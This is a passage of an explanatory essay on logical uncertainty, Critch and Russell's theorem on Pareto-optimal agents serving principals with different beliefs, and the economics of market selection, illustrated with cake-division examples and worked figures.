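A simpler way to handle logical uncertainty is to start with a probability distribution over sentences and update it by Bayes' rule whenever a proof appears. The online essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone can manipulate a reasoner that does this by choosing which proofs to present.

Suppose she gives A and B probabilities of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. When she learns that A implies B, she rules out the case in which A is true and B is false. That case had a probability of 1/4, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Learning that A implies a second such sentence lowers it to 1/5, and a third lowers it to 1/9. After ten implications it is 1/1,025. Every implication may be true without being evidence about A, because any sentence implies a theorem. To lower the probability of A in this way, the person choosing the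 proofs only needs enough theorems that the reasoner doesn't yet recognise.

The convergence theorem limits this kind of manipulation in a logical inductor. It holds for every deductive process, and so for every order of publication that a program can produce. Nobody following such a program can keep a price swinging forever, though they may move it a long way before it settles.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents an alternative by Sam Eisenstat that keeps Bayes' rule. It draws sentences at random and rejects any that contradict earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. With a suitable way of updating on proofs, nobody can manipulate the reasoner this way, and its probabilities converge to a coherent distribution. Neither property ensures that the reasoner recognises a pattern of theorems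 before the proofs arrive.

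## What must a policy do to serve principals who disagree about the facts?

A logical inductor sets prices but takes no actions. The second construction is for parties who need something done for them, and who may differ in both their goals and their beliefs. Economists call these parties principals and whoever acts for them an agent, which might be a lawyer, a company or a robot. The principals need to choose a policy for the agent, and they want one that is Pareto-optimal.

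### When the principals share a prior

The economist John Harsanyi solved the problem for people who agree about probabilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin and Pivato (2018) give a modern statement of his theorem in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Suppose that several people and an observer all rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the people are, and prefers one of them whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. Then the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant.

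If two principals share a prior, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses weights once and then always maximises the expected value of the same weighted sum of their utilities. The weights mean little without the scale of the utilities. If Alice doubles all her utilities and the agent halves her weight relative to Bob's, the agent's choices stay the same.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or split it in half. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities, with weight r on Alice's and 1 − r on Bob's, then giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it if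 r is between 1/3 and 2/3.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) add a disagreement to this example. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares what colour the cake is, and they must agree on the robot's policy before it sees the cake.

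One possible policy is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, in which Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with only 20 from an even split.

A robot that sees the colour and then applies fixed weights cannot let both principals expect 27. If r is Alice's weight, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and each principal expects 20. If r is above 2/3, Bob expects nothing, and if r is below 1/3, Alice expects nothing.

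When r is exactly 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake scores the same as splitting it, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie. If it gives her all of a red cake and splits a green one, she expects 29 and Bob expects 18. Bob's best result at this weight is 20, which he gets if the robot always splits. When r is 1/3, Alice's best result is also 20, again if the robot always splits.

Critch and Russell conclude that every policy of this kind is worse than the bet for at least one principal. Some of these policies are still Pareto optimal, such as giving Alice the cake whatever its colour, because she expects the full 30 and any change that Bob would welcome would lower that expectation. But if the weights are anywhere near equal, the policy splits the cake evenly, which Alice and Bob both consider worse than the bet.

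### One principal's outlook

Critch extends the result beyond cakes by representing each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the world is in some state at each of n steps. The agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and then takes an action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state.

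A principal's outlook specifies their probabilities for the first state, for each observation in each state, and for each next state after each action. It also includes a utility function over whole sequences of states, which needn't be a sum of rewards for each step.

Principals can disagree about the facts, including what states the world can be in. In Critch's version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors. In Critch and Russell's version, they disagree about the cake's real colour. Principals only have to agree on which actions and observations are possible and how many steps there are, so that the same policy makes sense in both outlooks.

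For a given policy, a principal's probability for a complete history is

P(first state) × the product, over all steps, of P(observation given state) × P(action given history) × P(next state given state and action).

The third of these factors, the probability of each action, is the same for every principal because the policy fixes it. The other factors may differ between principals.

Critch's theorem describes how a Pareto-optimal policy weighs the principals' expected utilities as observations come in. The proof has three steps.

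### First step: weights from geometry

We can plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. The robot has three choices if the cake is red and three if it is green, so there are nine policies. The bet is better for both principals than four of the others, including the even split, which leaves five policies.

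| Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 18/19 or more |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 | 9/11 to 18/19 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 2/11 to 9/11 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 1/19 to 2/11 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 1/19 or less |

The robot can also pick one of the nine policies at random at the start and follow it. Each principal's expected utility is then an average over the policies it might pick, so the achievable points fill a convex polygon, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

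Now take any Pareto-optimal policy. No achievable point lies both above and to the right of its point, so the polygon does not overlap the region there. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. Because the region extends without limit upwards and to the right, this line cannot slope upwards. Its equation is therefore w_A x + w_B y = c, where neither weight is negative, and rescaling makes the weights add up to 1. Every achievable point lies on or below the line, so the policy maximises

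w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B],

where E_A[U_A] is Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs and E_B[U_B] is Bob's by his. Conversely, a policy that maximises this sum with two positive weights is Pareto optimal, because a gain for one principal at no cost to the other would make the sum larger.

The last column of the table shows which weights select each policy. With equal weights, for example, the bet scores 27, the second policy 23.5 and the first 15.

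These fixed weights apply to what the principals expect before the robot has seen anything. The rule that failed in the previous example also used fixed weights, but applied them to what the principals expected once the robot had seen the colour. The two methods lead to the same choices when the principals share a prior, but can conflict when their priors differ. The remaining two steps work out what the method used here requires of the robot after it has looked.

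### Second step: a hidden coin

A single hypothetical decision problem begins with the toss of a weighted coin, whose result the robot never sees. With probability w_A the coin comes up "Alice", in which case the world works exactly as Alice believes and the robot's task is to maximise her utility. With probability w_B it comes up "Bob", in which case the world works exactly as Bob believes and the task is to maximise his utility.

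A policy's expected utility in this problem is w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B], the same sum as before. So we can find a policy that serves both principals by solving one ordinary decision problem.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, describe this as generalising a standard method for an agent that is unsure which model of its environment is correct. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) surveys the closely related "multi-model" problem, which maximises a weighted sum of a policy's returns under several models. With disagreeing principals, the coin selects a utility function as well as a model.

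Nobody has to believe in the coin, and Alice does not think that her wishes matter only if she is right about cakes. Critch calls the coin a fiction that ties what is true to what ought to be done, and philosophers often regard mixing the two as a confusion. But he suggests that a person who acted on a mixture of outlooks in this way might experience the shift towards one set of goals as finding the answer to a moral question.

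### Third step: Bayes' rule

Richard Bellman's principle of optimality lets an agent in an ordinary decision problem find an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step. After each history, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, given how it will act later.

With the hidden coin, an action's expected utility is an average of its value to Alice and its value to Bob, weighted by the probability of each coin result given the history. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "Alice" is proportional to w_A times the probability her outlook gave to the history. The probabilities of the robot's own actions are the same in both outlooks, so they cancel, and the history affects the weights only through the probability each principal gave to the observations, taking the robot's actions as given.

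After observations o_1, …, o_i and actions a_1, …, a_(i−1), the robot should therefore choose the action a that maximises

w_A × P_A(o_1, …, o_i given a_1, …, a_(i−1)) × E_A[U_A given the history and a]
+ w_B × P_B(o_1, …, o_i given a_1, …, a_(i−1)) × E_B[U_B given the history and a].

The robot uses Alice's beliefs to judge how well an action serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge how well it serves Bob. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's prior assigned to the robot's observations. A policy that follows this rule after every history maximises the weighted sum, and any policy that maximises the sum follows the rule after every history it can reach.

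Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. The robot still gives Alice everything if her weight is above 2/3, but it now uses her updated weight. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it all.

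The ranges in the table follow from the same rule. If Alice starts with weight w, a green cake lowers it to 0.1w/(0.1w + 0.9(1 − w)). Bob gets the whole green cake when this new weight is below 1/3, which happens when w is less than 9/11.

Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case. If the principals have the same prior, they give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes.

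In the opposite special case, the group's members differ only in their priors, as Acme's board members do. The weighted sum is then the expected utility of a single person whose prior is the weighted average of theirs, and who would have avoided the broker's trap.

### Two cakes

The weights also carry over from one decision to the next. Suppose the robot will divide a second cake tomorrow, each principal's utilities from the two cakes add up, and both principals regard the colours as independent, with each principal's probabilities staying the same from day to day. Starting from equal weights, the robot divides the first cake as before, but its division of the second depends on both colours.

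| Colours so far | Alice's weight | Second cake |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 81/82 | All to Alice |
| One of each | 1/2 | Split |
| Green, green | 1/82 | All to Bob |

After one red cake and one green cake, each principal has been right once, and the weights return to their starting values. The robot therefore splits the second cake, even if it is green, as Bob predicted.

Alice expects 27 from the first cake and 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9 from the second, for a total of 54.9. Bob expects the same total. If the robot instead reset the weights each morning and settled a separate bet on each cake, both principals would be worse off, each expecting a total of only 54.

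The weights change by the same rule as a Kelly bettor's wealth. But wealth gives a bettor influence over a price, while a larger weight gives Alice more influence over what the robot tries to achieve.

### Why one ordinary prior and utility function will not do

The robot does not behave like a person with a single prior and a single utility function over who gets the cake. Mongin and Pivato present Philippe Mongin's 1995 theorem, which rules out such a single prior and utility function in general. Suppose two people and an observer each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, and the observer respects every preference the two people share. If the two people have different utility functions and rank at least one pair of options the same way, they must have identical probabilities.

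In the cake example, an observer who respects unanimous preferences must value each policy as a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob expect from it. With weights of 1/2, the bet is worth 27, while always giving the cake to Alice and always giving it to Bob are each worth 15. But the bet always ends with one of them getting the whole cake, so an observer who cares only about who gets the cake cannot value the bet above both of those policies.

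The robot avoids the contradiction because the value it places on giving Alice the cake depends on the cake's colour. The hidden coin restores a single prior and a single utility function, but only by making utility depend on the coin as well as on how the cake is divided. The robot is coherent, but its goals depend on facts that neither principal cares about.

### When a weight is zero

The three papers use two definitions of Pareto optimality. Critch (2017) and Desai and colleagues accept a policy unless some alternative is strictly better for both principals. Economists call this weak Pareto optimality. Critch and Russell also reject a policy if an alternative is better for one principal and no worse for the other, which is the usual, stronger definition. All three papers state that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum in which a weight may be zero. This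 is true only under the weak definition.

Suppose Alice is certain that the cake will be red, Bob still gives green a 90% chance, and the starting weights are 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. If the cake turns out to be green, both terms in the formula are zero, because Alice gave green no chance and Bob has no weight. Any action then maximises the sum, so the robot may give the green cake to Alice. Giving it to Bob would raise his expected utility from 0 to 27 without lowering Alice's, as calculated from her own beliefs.

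*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains that maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal result in the strong sense, but some Pareto-optimal results maximise a weighted sum only if one of the weights is zero. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives the example of a disc-shaped set of achievable points. The edge is vertical at the rightmost point, so Bob can gain while Alice loses almost nothing. If Bob has any positive weight, moving a little way round the edge increases the sum.

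A robot with finitely many possible actions, observations and steps has finitely many policies that don't use chance. Its achievable points therefore form a polygon, or a many-sided solid if there are more than two principals, with no curved edges. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) proves that for problems of this kind, a solution is Pareto optimal in the strong sense exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with every weight positive. Requiring positive weights therefore repairs Critch and Russell's theorem. In the original example, even the policy of giving Alice every cake maximises such a sum, with weights such as 0.95 and 0.05.

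For sets with curved edges, Che and colleagues replace the single maximisation with a series of them. The first round may give some people zero weight, each later round chooses only among the options that tied in the round before, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight. In the green cake example, a second round would give the cake to Bob.

### What the theorem assumes

The principals must have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch calls these beliefs posteriors, while Critch and Russell call them priors. Both mean the beliefs the principals hold when they set up the agent, after each has taken the other's opinion into account. If Alice discovered that Bob had already looked at the cake, she would no longer want to bet on red. Critch suggests she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for what he knows, but the theorem does not cover such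 trades.

The policy must also be binding. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob expects no cake under the original policy and would much rather have half. The theorem compares policies by what the principals expect beforehand, and it assumes Bob cannot switch the robot off. Critch and Russell leave for later work the case in which principals keep some control over the agent.

Randomisation matters because the first step needs a convex set. Suppose the robot cannot see colours, half a cake is worth only 10, and the robot can't make random choices. The two principals can then get 30 and 0, 10 and 10, or 0 and 30. The even split is Pareto optimal, but it is not the best choice under any weights, because giving the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight always scores at least 15. If the robot can toss a coin for the cake, each principal expects 15, so the even split is no longer Pareto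 optimal. Critch assumes that the robot can store random numbers at the start, and that these affect the world only through its actions.

The theorem takes the starting weights as given. Giving every cake to Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob would be unlikely to agree to it. If each of them could insist on an even split, worth 20 to each, Bob would also reject the policy that gives him 18, and Alice would reject the one that gives her 18. Of the five policies in the table, the bet is the only one both would accept.

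Weights don't always determine a single policy either. When Alice's weight is exactly 9/11, the bet ties with the policy that gives her 29 and Bob 18, and so does any random mixture of the two. If the principals wanted a particular point between the two policies, such as 28 for Alice and 22.5 for Bob, they would have to specify the mixture as well as the weights.

### Wilson's syndicates

Economists had studied a similar problem half a century earlier. In "The Theory of Syndicates" (1968), Robert Wilson considered a group of people who make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. The members may differ in their probabilities and in their tolerance for risk. Wilson asked when such a group would behave as if it had one utility function and one set of probabilities.

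Wilson built on Karl Borch's work on how insurers share risks. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) recounts that Borch showed in 1962 that every Pareto-optimal agreement between insurers amounts to pooling their losses and dividing the total. Borch characterised these agreements by positive weights on the insurers' utilities, which, like the robot's weights, could take infinitely many values.

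Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, sets out the problem for people with different beliefs in a form that closely resembles Critch's. For each state of the world, the group divides what it has so as to maximise the sum of its members' utilities, each multiplied by the member's weight and by the probability that member gave to the state. Gollier even calls this a "cake-sharing problem". If members can divide the total in any proportion, the best division makes

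weight × probability × utility of one more dollar

equal for everyone.

Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights and will share $100 after learning the colour of the cake. If their utility is the logarithm of money, an extra dollar is worth 1/c to someone who has c dollars. If the cake is red, the rule requires 0.9/c_A = 0.1/c_B, so Alice gets $90 and Bob gets $10. Kelly betting would produce the same division.

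The same weights lead to different divisions under other utility functions. Suppose instead that the utility of an extra dollar shrinks at a constant rate as wealth grows, in proportion to e^(−c/10). Under the rule, Alice must then get 10 × ln 9, or about $22, more than Bob, so she gets $61 and he gets $39. Red multiplies the ratio of their weights by nine in both cases, but the principals are more risk-averse in the second case and agree to a smaller bet.

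Gollier uses this framework to show that each member's beliefs should count in the group's decisions about risk in proportion to that member's share of the group's total risk tolerance. If a member with a quarter of the total raises her probability for a state by 1%, the group should act as though its own probability had risen by 0.25%. A member whom the others fully insure against a risk has no influence on how the group handles it. As with prices in a betting market, the group's probability is an ordinary weighted average of the members' probabilities under logarithmic utility and a geometric average under exponential utility.

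Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result on when a group resembles one person. They showed that when members' beliefs differ, contracts in which each share rises linearly with the payoff are sufficient but not necessary for the group to resemble one person.

Most of this work concerns a payoff that the group divides once, but Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) treats a sequence of decisions in a special case that he could solve explicitly. There too, the group acts like an individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. Critch's theorem covers any finite sequence of observations and actions, including actions that change what the agent will observe later. It also covers choices that no payment can offset, where the policy can reward the principal who predicted better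 only by pursuing more of what that principal wants.

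## Does influence end up with the better predictor?

A Pareto-optimal robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to each new observation, and a Kelly bettor's share of the wealth changes in the same way. These factors compound, so a party that forecasts only modestly better than the others can eventually hold almost all the influence.

### How fast the weights move

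Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that sees the answer to one yes-or-no question a day. Alice always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and Bob always gives it 0.6. In fact each answer is "yes" with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A "yes" multiplies the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and a "no" multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4.

The logarithm of the ratio is easier to follow because its daily changes add. A "yes" lowers it by 0.405 and a "no" raises it by 1.386. On average it rises by 0.3 × 1.386 − 0.7 × 0.405, or about 0.132 a day.

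This drift has a simple interpretation. Statisticians measure how far a forecast p is from a true frequency f by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p) = f × ln(f/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)).

It is the extra log loss per question, on average, of someone who forecasts p instead of f. It is zero when p equals f and positive otherwise. When we subtract Bob's divergence from Alice's, the terms that contain only f cancel, which leaves

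D(0.9) − D(0.6) = f × ln(0.6/0.9) + (1 − f) × ln(0.4/0.1).

The right-hand side is the average daily change in the log ratio. With f = 0.7, Alice's divergence is about 0.154 and Bob's is about 0.022, so the log ratio moves towards Bob by about 0.132 a day on average.

After 50 days with exactly 35 "yes" answers, the log ratio has risen by 6.6, and Bob has about 740 times Alice's weight. But a few more or fewer "yes" answers would make a large difference.

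| "Yes" answers in 50 days | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|
| 32 | 160,000 to 1 for Bob |
| 35 | 740 to 1 for Bob |
| 38 | 3.4 to 1 for Bob |
| 41 | 63 to 1 for Alice |

Alice is still ahead after 50 days in about 14% of runs. After 200 days she is ahead in only about 1%, because the drift grows in proportion to the number of days, while the typical random swing grows only with its square root.

The divergence is larger for overconfidence than for an equal amount of caution. If Alice had said 0.8, she would have been as far from 0.7 as Bob, but her divergence would have been 0.028, compared with his 0.022. Bob would still have won, although he would have needed about 1,000 days to reach 740 to 1.

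### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the weighting rule in a simulation. They modified FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves across a grid and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. Their grid had a goal for each of two principals. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not aim for.

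The researchers computed the policy before the agent set out. An exact policy would need a best action for every square and every possible weight between 0 and 1, so they approximated it using point-based value iteration, which calculates values at only 331 points.

In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent started towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. By frame 9, eight successful moves had raised the ratio about sixfold, and the agent turned down towards goal 1.

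In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had assigned slipping zero probability, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

A single slip proves that the ice is slippery. Eight moves without a slip are inconclusive, because even on slippery ice the agent would start with such a run about 17% of the time. It would then turn towards the wrong goal, at least until it slipped.

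The researchers also estimated the expected reward of the losing principal, who might be tempted to withdraw, throughout each run. From each position along the route, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world the loser believed in and averaged the rewards. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9, because Principal 2 expected a slip before long and a single slip would have given it all the weight. The expected reward dropped sharply once the agent turned. In the second run, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed as soon as its weight reached zero.

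One conference reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper complained that the grid had very few states and that the agent could always see where it was, although the theorem covers agents with only partial information. Another asked for more experiments in partially observable settings. A reviewer also objected to the term "reinforcement learning", since the agent works out its policy from models it is given and does not learn from rewards. These criticisms seem fair. The theorem already guarantees this behaviour for an exact solution, so the runs mainly confirm that an approximate method can find it on a small grid.

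### Market selection

Economists have long asked whether markets move wealth to the people with the most accurate beliefs. In 1964 Paul Cootner argued that traders who consistently forecast stock prices better than average would grow richer and push prices closer to their true values. This idea became known as the market selection hypothesis.

Early results were mixed. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves by the same rule, people who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. If nobody does that, people with inaccurate beliefs may keep some of it. Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), let people choose how much to save. He found that among people with the same discount factor, which is the value they place on utility one period later relative to utility now, those who predict accurately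 prosper and drive the rest out of the market.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing consumption over time, provided the total stays within fixed bounds. The argument starts from Gollier's rule for sharing a payoff, with a factor added for patience. At every date t and after every history, the division makes

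weight × (discount factor)^t × probability given to the history × utility of one more dollar

equal for everyone. If Alice and Bob are equally patient and Alice predicts worse, the probability she gave to the history becomes a vanishing fraction of his. The utility of her next dollar must therefore become enormous compared with his, which can happen only if her consumption approaches zero.

Attitudes to risk affect how quickly this happens. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and divide $100 after the 50 answers in the example, when the ratio is 740 to 1. If both have logarithmic utility, Alice gets 14 cents. If both have the more cautious utility −1/wealth, she gets $3.55. In both cases her share eventually disappears.

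However, patience can outweigh accuracy. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), each person has a survival index, the logarithm of their discount factor minus their divergence from the truth. The share of anyone whose index is below the highest shrinks toward zero. If Bob's discount factor is 0.85 and Alice's is 0.98, his index is −0.184 and hers is −0.174, so Alice ends up with everything even though she is the worse forecaster. For Critch's robot, patience is part of each principal's utility function and doesn't affect the weights, though an impatient principal still cares less about what the robot does later.

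A high average return doesn't ensure survival either. Suppose a bettor divides all her money between "yes" and "no" each day in proportion to her beliefs, and each dollar on the correct answer pays $2. If the true chance of "yes" is 0.7, Alice, who believes it is 0.9, earns an average of 32% a day, while a bettor who correctly believes it is 0.7 earns 16%. But over ten days with seven "yes" answers, Alice turns $1 into $0.49, and the accurate bettor turns it into $2.28. Alice's average is high only because of rare runs in which she becomes very rich.

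In 1991 Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that overconfident traders could survive as a group because a few lucky ones would make up for the losses of the rest. Blume and Easley reply that the argument depends on averaging over infinitely many traders before looking at the long run. In any finite group, every overconfident trader's share of the wealth eventually shrinks to nothing, so the group's share does too.

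Even people who learn the truth can lose their influence if they learn it slowly. Blume and Easley show that, among equally patient Bayesians who all converge on the right answer, the influence of those with more unknown quantities to estimate shrinks to zero. Suppose Carol is certain from the start that the frequency of "yes" is 0.7, while Dan begins by treating every frequency as equally likely. After 1,000 answers, of which 700 are "yes", Dan's forecast is 0.6996, but Carol has about 28 times his weight. After 100,000 answers in the same proportion, she has about 275 times his weight. Dan's early errors still reduce his weight, and his later, ever smaller errors reduce it further.

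### When people cannot bet on everything

The market results assume complete markets, in which people can bet on every event that might matter. If some bets are unavailable, the better forecaster may lose.

Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient traders buy the only asset on sale. One knows that the asset doubles the money invested, and the other believes that it triples the money. Under the example's utility function, the first trader saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the second saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's grows by half every period. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the trader with correct beliefs has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

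Spending more now is the right choice given what he knows. His problem is that he can't bet against the optimist. If the market also offered a security that paid only when the asset tripled investors' money, he could take the optimist's wealth by selling it to him.

Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, find a similar reversal. In their model, one type of person knows the probabilities of future income, and the other is still learning them by Bayes' rule. With complete markets, the learner loses wealth, but when people can trade only a risk-free bond, the learner accumulates wealth and the better-informed person ends up at the borrowing limit.

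Incomplete markets can favour people with wrong beliefs, but Sandroni found that people with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs still have an advantage, as Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection*. Selection for correct beliefs can also fail when total consumption grows too quickly, according to *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010).

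A robot with a Pareto-optimal policy is closer to a complete market, because its policy can depend on anything it observes. Disagreements about things it never observes, directly or indirectly, are like missing bets, because the principals' weights stay the same no matter how wrong a principal is about them.

### When everyone is wrong

In the opening example, Bob ends up with nearly all the weight even though his forecast of 0.6 is wrong. If he and Alice share aims, the robot eventually acts as though the chance of "yes" were 0.6. A fixed average with one third of the weight on Alice's forecast and two thirds on Bob's would have given exactly 0.7.

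*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that markets, by selecting the most accurate person, lose any accuracy they could have gained from opposite errors cancelling out. The paper looks for conditions under which a crowd can stay accurate, using a model in which some people's beliefs depend partly on the market consensus. The fixed average works in our example only because we know the true frequency. With other errors, it could be less accurate than Bob alone.

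If two wrong forecasters are equally far from the truth, neither wins. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 0.5, with Alice now at 0.6 and Bob at 0.4. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.5, and each "no" divides it by 1.5. The log ratio has no drift, but like a running count of heads minus tails, it eventually passes any level in either direction, again and again. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that prices in such a market never settle. Here they would swing between nearly 0.4 and nearly 0.6.

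For a robot, this would mean serving Alice almost exclusively for a long time, then Bob for a long time, with only luck determining which of them it serves. If there are at least four possible outcomes and people differ in patience, someone's influence can shrink to zero even if they have correct beliefs and tie for the highest survival index.

### Which observations count

Under Critch's theorem, every input the robot receives affects how much influence each principal has, even if the input is irrelevant to what the principals want. A principal who is good at predicting trivial facts therefore gains control over important decisions.

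In the earlier cake example, Alice expects the cakes to be red and Bob expects them to be green, each with 90% confidence. Suppose the robot first records the weather for 50 days, and it rains on 35 of them. If Alice gave rain a probability of 0.6 each day and Bob gave it 0.9, her weight is about 740 times his when the first cake arrives. Each green cake multiplies Bob's relative weight by nine, so he needs three in a row to about match her. The robot therefore gives Alice the first two green cakes, even though Bob predicted their colour correctly, and splits the third between them.

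The principals could tell the robot to ignore the weather, but each expects to gain weight by forecasting it, so both would usually expect to lose something by giving that instruction. The problem is much larger for a robot with a camera. An image may contain a million numbers. If one principal's model has a log loss that is lower by an average of only 0.00001 per number, a single image multiplies the ratio of weights by about 22,000 in that principal's favor. This advantage may come only from a better model of the camera's noise.

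The robot's actions also affect which observations arrive, and it may choose an action that produces no evidence about who is right.

Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.95, there is only one cake, and checking its colour reduces each principal's utility by one unit. Alice would get the whole cake whether it was red or green, so the robot doesn't check, and her weight stays at 0.95 even if the cake is green. With a long series of cakes ahead, checking would be worth the lost utility, because the robot could switch to favouring Bob if green cakes kept appearing. Whether a principal with little weight gets a chance to gain more by predicting correctly therefore depends on how much checking would benefit the policy as a whole.

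### Weight that does not come back

Principal 1 on the frozen lake lost all influence after a single slip. No later observation could restore it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Blume and Easley exclude from their analysis anyone who assigns zero probability to a possible outcome, on the grounds that such a person would not survive anyway.

The penalty can be out of proportion to the error. If the ice really caused one slip in every 1,000 moves, "never" would be much more accurate than "one move in five", but Principal 1 would still lose all influence at the first slip. Had Principal 1 assigned slips a probability of 1 in 10,000, the slip would have divided the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 2,000, and 35 successful moves would have made up for it.

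A very small but nonzero weight can recover, though it may take a long time. Suppose Alice again forecasts 0.9 and Bob 0.6, and the true frequency of "yes" is 0.7 for 1,000 days and 0.9 from then on. By day 1,000 the log ratio has typically moved 132 in Bob's favour. Alice's forecasts are now exactly right, but the ratio moves back by only 0.226 a day on average, so she needs about 580 days to recover the weight she lost. For most of that time the robot gives her interests almost no weight.

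A rule that gradually discounted old observations would respond sooner, as the market of cautious bettors did in Beygelzimer and colleagues' simulation. But a Pareto-optimal policy cannot discount them, because its weights depend on the probability each principal gave to the whole history. The principals' priors can allow for change, which would let their forecasts adapt, though their weights would still reflect every forecast they had made.

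### Traders that start late

A logical inductor can respond to a strategy that becomes profitable only after a long time. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, a trader loses influence only through its own losses, so if it places its first order on day 1,000,000, all its copies still have their full budgets.

Suppose a pattern in mathematical sentences changes on day 1,001. A trader that bet on the new pattern from the beginning may have lost money for 1,000 days, and its copies with small budgets may have stopped trading. But its losses are finite, so copies with large enough budgets are still trading. The list also includes an otherwise identical program that waits until day 1,001 to bet, so it has no losses to recover.

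A principal cannot wait like this, because her prior assigns a probability to every observation from the first day. A Kelly bettor who knows the market price can wait by agreeing with it until she has something to add, since her wealth stays the same until then.

A trader that waits to start trading may still gain influence slowly. The list contains a version of the trader for every possible starting day, so most of these versions are far down the list, where a trader may make an enormous profit before prices respond.

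## Is a plan that people accept for opposite reasons a good plan?

Alice and Bob both accept the bet on the colour of the cake because each expects to win it. Alice thinks red is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely, so they cannot both be right. If an outsider gives red probability p, she values the bet at 30p for Alice and 30(1 − p) for Bob, which totals 30 whatever p is. Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each, or 40 in total.

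Adding the two figures assumes that a unit of Alice's utility counts as much as a unit of Bob's, and expected utility theory gives no way to compare them. But the objection doesn't depend on that comparison. Alice prefers the bet to the split only if she gives red a probability above 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if he gives red a probability below 1/3, so no single probability would lead them both to accept.

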